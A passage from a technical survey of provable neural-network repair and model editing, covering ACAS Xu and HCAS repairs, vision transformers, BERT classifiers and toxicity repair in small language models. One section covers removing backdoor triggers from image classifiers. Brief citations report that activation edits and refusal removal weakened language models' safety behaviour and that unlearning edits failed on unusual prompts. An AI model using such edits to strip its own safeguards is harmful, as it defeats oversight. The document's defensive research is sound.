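This is strong evidence for ProRepair but weaker evidence for early layers in general, because ProRepair also uses gradient descent instead of a linear program and aims for a box of safe features. The box does not seem to explain the difference, since accuracy also stayed high when Ma and colleagues replaced it with a single point. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of layer and the gradient descent. Separating them would require running the same method on early and late layers. The PRDNN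 experiments did this, and late layers gave better results on SqueezeNet. For now, the safest course is to try several layers and compare the results on data not used in the repair.

### New violations

Besides measuring accuracy, some researchers tested whether a repair broke a safety rule that the network had previously satisfied. Fu and Li repaired an HCAS network so that it would advise a strong right turn when an intruder was close and approaching from the left. They then tested the mirror image of this rule, a strong left turn for an intruder from the right. The original network had satisfied the mirror rule in 79 linear regions, and the table shows the share of those regions that became faulty.

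| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN, first layer | PRDNN, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

PRDNN's last-layer repairs of 20, 50 and 87 regions also had identical accuracy, so they were probably the same repair. If so, correcting 20 regions also corrected the other 67, but it caused violations in two thirds of the regions that had obeyed the mirror-image rule.

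Tao and colleagues ran a much larger test on ACAS Xu. After repairing 24 small boxes, they checked about 284 million points where the original network had satisfied all five relevant safety properties. APRNN's repaired network violated them at 0.60% of these points, or about 1.7 million, and PRDNN's at 0.45%. APRNN's network also corrected 100% of the known violations outside the boxes, and PRDNN's corrected 93%.

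### An independent comparison

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair tools on five image classifiers. It used separate images for the repairs, for choosing the best repaired network and for the final test. Some earlier studies had used test images for the repairs, which the paper gives as one reason practitioners distrust published results.

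The 16 tools tested included REASSURE and 3M-DNN, which looks for small changes in several layers. The survey lists PRDNN and APRNN but did not test them. The table shows the averages for each kind of tool.

| What the tools change | Test errors corrected | Test images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, by retraining or fine-tuning (6 tools) | 14.8% | 1.9% |
| Selected neurons (8 tools) | 7.3% | 1.7% |
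| One layer, or an added patch (3M-DNN and REASSURE) | 6.0% | 0.9% |

Tools that corrected more errors usually caused more new ones. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier, corrected 36% of the errors on one classifier but caused new errors on 12% of the test images. GenMuNN caused almost no new errors, but it corrected no existing ones on four of the five classifiers. *RepTran* (2026) found the same pattern in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Its tool corrected the most errors in all 18 tests but also broke significantly more correct answers.

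The averages do not all cover the same classifiers, because many tools failed on some of them. REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, so it did not work on three of the five classifiers. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on the largest.

On handwritten digits, REASSURE caused the classifier to get 7 of 5,000 test images (0.14%) wrong that it had previously classified correctly. The classifier was convolutional, so the patch probably acted on features, in which case REASSURE does not guarantee locality for the images. The repair also raised the success rate of an adversarial attack by about a tenth, to 89%. The steep edges of the patches may be responsible, but the study did not test this. On the same classifier, Editable Training instead reduced the attack's success rate to 16%.

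3M-DNN had a different side effect. Repairing a face classifier with it caused new errors on 3.2% of the test images and increased the difference in error rates between racial groups by 44%. The method searches for small changes that correct particular inputs, and its objective includes nothing to prevent new errors from falling disproportionately on one group.

You et al. suggest averaging the scores of the original and repaired networks, which reduced side effects in their tests. But averaging can break the guarantee of a provable repair. At the corner (1, 1), the original toy network outputs 3 and the repaired one outputs 2, so their average is 2.5, which is above the limit.

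### Repairing a network again

A later repair can bring back an old fault. Suppose the toy network's first repair lowers a from 1 to 0.5, so that the output at (1, 1) is 2. This also lowers the output at (0, 1), which equals a, to 0.5. If a second repair must bring that output up to at least 0.9, the smallest repair raises a to 0.9, but the output at (1, 1) is then 2.8, above the limit again.

Solving for both requirements together avoids this. The smallest l1 repair of the original network is then a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a total change of 0.9 instead of 0.5. This repair also lowers the output at (1, 0) from 2 to 0.4, although neither requirement concerned that corner. As requirements are added, there are fewer repairs to choose from, so it is harder to avoid changing the output at other inputs.

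In experiments, repairing more inputs at once generally reduces accuracy more. On digit classifiers with GELU activation, using APRNN to repair one foggy image lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, ten images by 13, 50 by 33 and 100 by 42. Adding more inputs can also make a repair impossible. On CIFAR10, APRNN repaired five six-dimensional regions at once in all 20 attempts, ten regions in 19 attempts and 15 regions in none. Each of these experiments repaired all its inputs together, so they do not show the effect of repairing the same network repeatedly over time.

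Fu and Li prove that later REASSURE patches do not undo earlier ones, but their proof assumes a single specification for all the regions. Tao and colleagues point out that if neighbouring regions have different specifications, the repaired network's output can be wrong on their shared border.

Patches for touching regions also depend on each other, because each one extends over the later regions. Adding another touching region therefore means either rebuilding the earlier patches or starting a new repair from the repaired network.

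### Why average accuracy can hide damage

Drawdown is a difference between two averages, so it is zero if a repair corrects 200 test images and breaks 200 others. *NeuRecover* calls this the "shuffling effect" of retraining: many answers improve and many get worse, sometimes within a single class, while total accuracy stays about the same or rises. Much of a safety engineer's earlier analysis of the network's errors is then out of date. Counting the newly wrong answers, as You and colleagues did, reveals these changes.

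The damage may also fall mainly on one kind of input. *NeuRecover* reports that when Arachne repaired one type of error on CIFAR10, errors in a different class rose sharply. Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage, because a class or situation that makes up 0.5% of the test set can lower the average by at most 0.5 percentage points, even if the network gets every such example wrong.

Rare situations may not appear in the test set. In one ACAS Xu experiment, PRDNN broke none of the 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had handled correctly before the repair. Even if the sample had been representative, this would only show with 95% confidence that the repair breaks fewer than about one such input in 1,800. For an aircraft controller that chooses advisories repeatedly, that could still mean frequent errors. The sample came from a few two-dimensional slices, so the result is even weaker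 evidence about the rest of the input space.

A larger sample lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. Ruling out a particular kind of damage requires adding the property at risk to the specification, as Tao and colleagues did when they repaired property 8 together with properties 1 to 4. This only works for properties that someone has written down, and nobody has written down properties for most of what an image classifier does.

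## 2024–2026: transformers, language models and the comparison with model editing

The lack of written properties is an even greater problem for language models, whose outputs are free text. These models are also transformers, and most provable repair methods can change only a transformer's last layer.

### Why attention is hard to repair

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or square patches in an image, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. To set how much each token contributes to another, a layer multiplies numbers computed from the two tokens, takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This normalisation, called softmax, produces weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average values computed from the tokens.

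Attention multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the input, so its output is a curved function of the input. A transformer therefore has no linear regions for PRDNN to list or REASSURE to patch. Nawas and colleagues note that APRNN cannot repair the attention layers either.

PRoViT repairs only the last layer of a vision transformer. Because the earlier layers don't change, they always produce the same features for a given image, however complicated they are. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to the last layer that makes the repair, as in other last-layer methods.

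### PRoViT: thousands of images

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer with about 86 million weights, and its last layer maps 768 features to 1,000 classes. The standard linear program for repairing that layer has 769,000 unknowns in total, plus 999 inequalities per image, and it ran out of memory with more than 700 images.

PRoViT changes only the weights of classes that are the correct answer for some image on the repair list. With four such classes, the program has 3,076 unknowns and four inequalities per image. The other 996 scores do not change, so the correct class's score only has to exceed those of the three other repaired classes and the image's highest original score. For 700 images from 14 classes, this cut the time from 28,115 seconds to 261, with almost the same effect on accuracy.

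The shortcut can rule out small repairs. Suppose an image of a traffic light scores 3 for traffic light, 5 for street sign and 4 for parking meter, and the repair can change the weights for the first two. Scores of 4.5, 3.5 and 4 would correct the answer, but PRoViT requires a score above 5 for traffic light.

Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the last layer until the network classified every listed image correctly, and combining one round of fine-tuning with the linear program. All these versions guarantee that the network classifies each listed image correctly, but the guarantee doesn't cover even a slightly different copy of a listed image. Because the list is finite, running the network on every image is enough to prove the guarantee. The linear program is useful because it reliably finds suitable weights and keeps the change small.

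The table shows repairs of ViT-L/32, which has about 300 million weights and had an accuracy of 77.0% before repair. Each cell gives the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs, the accuracy gained on similar images (both in percentage points) and the time taken.

| Method | 2,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 76.8 / 24.7 / 8,502 s | unfinished after 20,000 s |
| Linear program, last layer | 0.01 / 43.8 / 440 s | 0.02 / 31.7 / 3,095 s |
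| Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.22 / 53.4 / 537 s | 3.24 / 36.2 / 3,960 s |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | 0.08 / 49.1 / 541 s | 0.74 / 37.8 / 3,576 s |

Fine-tuning all the layers ruined the network's performance on ordinary photographs, while the linear program barely changed it. But the 2,000 images came from just 20 photographs, with fog, frost, snow or brightness added at five strengths and five angles. The similar images all belonged to the four repaired classes, and the ordinary photographs had no added weather, so neither test could show whether the repaired network now mistakes other objects in fog for traffic lights.

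PRoViT's shortcut saves less time when the images to be repaired come from more classes. For 2,000 images from 400 classes, the linear program took 42 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, while fine-tuning the last layer took 53 seconds and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

Last-layer repair worked less well on older, convolutional networks. With the linear program for 2,000 images, ResNet152 lost 11.3 points and VGG19 lost 1.0. Nawas and colleagues describe the losses on both networks as extremely high, but VGG19's loss was that high only with fine-tuning (56 points). They do not explain the difference between the architectures.

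### Repairing text classifiers

A text classifier often has only two classes, so its last layer has few weights to adjust. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs the layer before it in two language models, BERT and DistilBERT. That layer has 768 × 768 weights, but an activation function follows it, so the scores are not linear in the weights. WARP approximates this function by its tangent, solves a quadratic program, recalculates the tangent and repeats. It accepts the repair only when the actual network classifies every listed sentence correctly by a set margin. Further constraints protect the classifications of several hundred other sentences.

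WARP corrected the errors on all the listed sentences, about 100 for sentiment and 50 for entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Attackers had altered these sentences to cause the errors. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after repair.

| Task and model | Ordinary sentences | Other altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 98.2 → 91.4 | 22.3 → 69.0 |
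| Sentiment, BERT | 98.5 → 92.7 | 23.2 → 64.7 |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 99.2 → 83.8 | 37.4 → 44.1 |
| Entailment, BERT | 99.0 → 86.2 | 39.3 → 47.9 |

The repair clearly generalized on sentiment. On entailment, the repaired networks still did worse than guessing between the two answers on altered sentences, and they lost 13 to 15 points of accuracy on ordinary ones. When Hsu and colleagues left out the constraints that protect other sentences, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell almost to zero.

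WARP also proves that each corrected answer stays the same if the vector entering the repaired layer moves by less than a certain distance. All the attention layers come before that layer, so applying the guarantee to a reworded input would still require working out how far the rewording moves the vector.

### Regions around a sentence

PREPARED goes further, because its proof for BERT covers a region at the start of the network. A language model first looks up each token's vector, its embedding, in a table. In the experiment with 66 sentences, the proof allowed input values to change by up to 0.0001. A word cannot change by 0.0001, so the region must be a neighbourhood of the embeddings. When Tao and Thakur tried changes of up to 0.0005, their verifier could handle only 26 sentences. PREPARED made the answers to all 26 provably robust, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

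These proofs cover infinitely many inputs, but the original sentence may be the only sentence in the region covered. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha found that replacing one token with another in a small transformer moved the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the distance their proof covered. A proof at this scale rules out errors from small changes to the embeddings, whether they come from numerical disturbances or from an attacker who can alter the embeddings directly. It doesn't cover typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases.

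A region wide enough to contain a word's synonyms would also contain a vast number of vectors that correspond to no word. The network would have to behave correctly on those too, and the bounds would be much looser.

### Model editing: a layer as a memory

Researchers who want to correct a language model use model editing more often than provable repair. Model editing inserts new associations into one or more chosen layers. Meng and colleagues introduced two well-known methods, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023. Both correct facts stated as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". ROME inserts one fact at a time, whereas MEMIT can insert thousands together by changing several layers.

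Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, explain the idea behind such edits. A layer with weights W turns an input vector k, the key, into an output vector Wk, the value. Its weights act as a memory that returns a value for each key. To store a new value v* under a key k*, the editor looks for new weights W′ that satisfy W′k* = v* and change the values of the existing keys as little as possible, measured by the sum of squares. The solution is

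W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys. No search over weights is necessary, although ROME and MEMIT first have to find a value v* that makes the rest of the model state the new fact.

For example, let W = (2, 1), and suppose the layer has received the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. The key (1, 1) gives 3 but should give 8. The formula changes W to (3, 5), which gives 8 but also raises the output for (1, 0) from 2 to 3 and for (0, 1) from 1 to 5. The output for the rarer key changes more because the common key's error is counted four times in the sum of squares.

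The same example explains several weaknesses of editing:

- A paraphrase produces a slightly different key, such as (1, 0.8). Its output rises from 2.8 to 7, close to the new value but not equal to it.
- Later edits can undo earlier ones. Restoring the output for (1, 0) to 2 changes W to (2, 5), and the edited key then gives 7 instead of 8.
- Consequences of the new fact have keys of their own. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, nothing in the formula requires the model to name the Tiber as the nearest large river.

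MEMIT reduces the conflict between edits by calculating them together. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts each change to directions that a sample of neutral text hardly uses. Its protection depends on how well that sample represents the text the model will process later. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that reported gradual and then catastrophic forgetting when researchers edited models on a large scale.

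Recent work on other kinds of edit has also found side effects. Uddin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding even a random vector to a model's activations weakened its safety behaviour, and a 2026 study in which removing a model's tendency to refuse requests changed unrelated decisions. Edits meant to erase dangerous knowledge have passed their benchmarks but failed on unusual prompts.

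### Choosing which layer of a vision model to edit

Yang and colleagues use the update to remove backdoors from image classifiers. They take the key from an image containing the attacker's trigger and the new value from a copy without it, so the trigger no longer affects the edited layer's output.

The method scores each layer by combining how much its features contribute to the difference between the two predictions with the direction in which the edit would change the weights. It edits the layer with the highest score, then scores the layers again, stopping when the predictions are close enough or the loss of accuracy exceeds a set limit. The table shows accuracy and then the attack's success rate, both in percent.

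| Method and clean images used | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 93.7 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 87.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 | 91.6 / 13.2 | 68.4 / 21.9 |
| Editing the final layer, 1 | 92.9 / 2.6 | 67.9 / 3.0 |
| Editing the selected layers, 1 | 93.7 / 1.3 | 66.8 / 1.6 |
| Editing the selected layers, 20 | 93.6 / 0.3 | 68.8 / 0.1 |

These are good results for so few images, although selecting the layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by another 1.1 points when only one image was available. The owner must already know what the trigger looks like to make the clean copy.

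The method also worked on a network that had learned to treat coloured patches beside a skin lesion as a sign that the lesion was benign. Before the edit, the network correctly classified 87.5% of the images with patches and 61.5% of those without. After the edit, it correctly classified 62.5% and 61.0%. It had stopped relying on the patches but was no better at recognising lesions.

Yang and colleagues do not prove anything about the network's final answers. They argue that existing associations survive because the network was trained on triggered images, so the new key is a combination of keys it has already learned. In the example above, however, (1, 1) is a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the edit still changed the output for both.

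### Repairing what a language model writes

A direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*. They corrected toxic continuations of prompts about gender in five language models with up to about 3 billion weights, using either an adaptation of WARP or an adaptation of AlphaEdit. FORGE prepares and checks each repair in the same way for both:

1. The model continues a prompt, always choosing the token with the highest score. A separate program rates the toxicity of the text after every token, from 0 to 1.
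2. When the rating passes 0.1, FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one most responsible.
3. It tries the 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable.
4. The editing method changes the weights to favour the best acceptable token.
5. The model writes the continuation again. FORGE reverses the edit if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

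The WARP version changes the output layer, which converts the model's last vector into a score for every token. No activation function follows, so the constraints are exactly linear. They require the acceptable token's score to exceed those of the selected toxic tokens by at least 0.1, and they preserve the model's choices on neutral prompts and in earlier repairs. The solver found a solution every time. The AlphaEdit version changes layers in the middle of the model and has no such constraints.

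Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The table shows the reduction in toxicity on 1,886 other prompts, then the increase in perplexity.

| Model | WARP version | AlphaEdit version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 71% / 7.4% | 91% / 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76% / 6.9% | 72% / 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% / 6.3% | 71% / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% / 20.4% | 88% / 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% / 11.9% | 94% / 10.5% |

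The AlphaEdit version of FORGE did less damage than the WARP version to all five models and reduced toxicity more in three, but only the WARP version provides proofs about individual token choices. Both did far better than fine-tuning the whole model on the same few dozen prompts, which at least quintupled perplexity. On GPT-2, a stricter stopping rule limited that increase to 23%, still well above what either version of FORGE caused.

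The WARP version's guarantee also holds only for the exact text before the repaired token, and only if the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chatbots often sample instead, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. A lead of 0.1 then leaves the toxic token about 90% as likely as the acceptable one. Both versions check the whole continuation, but the check allows toxicity to rise by 0.02 after each of up to 15 edits, so in principle it could rise by 0.3. This did not happen in the GPT-2 experiment, where all nine faulty continuations ended below the threshold.

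Hsu and colleagues say that the guarantees cover only the samples used in the repair. The reduction on the other prompts is an empirical result, measured with the same toxicity rating that guided the repair. If the rating program fails to detect some kind of insult, both the repair and the evaluation will miss it.

### What would a specification say?

Property 8 of ACAS Xu specifies a box of inputs and two allowed advisories. The requirement that a language model "never gives harmful advice" has no such specification. Its inputs would have to include every prompt in every language and any earlier conversation. Its allowed outputs depend on who is asking and why, since the same answer about a drug dose may be useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone planning self-harm. Several answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Tao and Thakur give chatbots as an example of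 a system whose safety properties are hard to define.

A faster solver would not help with this. Researchers instead prove something about a substitute that they can define:

| Substitute | What a proof would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of prompts | The model responds acceptably to those prompts | Every other prompt, including paraphrases |
| A neighbourhood of embeddings | Small numerical changes do not alter the answer | Most changes of wording |
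| A small classifier that rates the text | No output gets a forbidden rating | Harmful text that the classifier misses |
| One circuit inside the model | The circuit performs a stated task | What the rest of the model does |

Testing every prompt is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. For continuous inputs, Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite series of tests can establish that an edit has removed a skill if the tester follows fixed rules and sees only the outputs. The skill can survive in a narrow region between any two tested points. They built an edited network that passed 40,401 tests and still had such a region, and ordinary training produced three more such networks out of 160 small ones with four or five inputs.

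The classifier substitute may not require a repair. A program can rate each answer before the user sees it and replace any that fails with a fixed refusal. This guarantees that no answer with a forbidden rating reaches the user, much as Leino and colleagues' final layer enforces its rules, without changing the model's weights. The difficult part is building a classifier whose ratings match what people mean by harm.

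*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit, a small part of a model, makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared set. The paper states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

Other certificates rely on a sample of inputs instead of covering every input. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies extracted parts of models with up to about 3 billion weights on recorded prompts, but does not cover unseen ones. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) estimates how often any of a permitted set of small changes to 21,874 output weights would alter a required prediction. In one configuration of a 1.7-billion-weight model, this happened on none of 8,192 sampled texts, which gives an upper limit of 0.121% on the failure rate for new texts from the same source. The certificate measures how safe those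 changes are, but it doesn't correct a fault.

Uddin and colleagues come closest to a certified edit over a whole region. They switch off the part of a transformer responsible for one skill, rather than search for new weights. They then use a verifier to prove that this skill is gone and another remains. The skills are simple, such as detecting whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks.

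For a tiny transformer that reads six tokens, with eight numbers per token, the proof covers every possible input text. The solver allows each position to hold any weighted mixture of the tokens' embeddings. These mixtures include all the real tokens, so the solver does not have to try each text separately. With 12 numbers per token and noise added to the embeddings, the solver ran out of time even on a simpler version with one attention head.

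For a somewhat larger transformer with standard softmax attention, the proof required bound propagation. It showed that the skill was absent for embedding changes of up to 0.0091. An attack first restored the skill at 0.03, so it is unknown whether the edit holds between those two distances.

Uddin and colleagues write that applying this method to a harmful capability requires a procedure for deciding whether a given output shows that capability. For quotation marks, the procedure can be a program that counts them.
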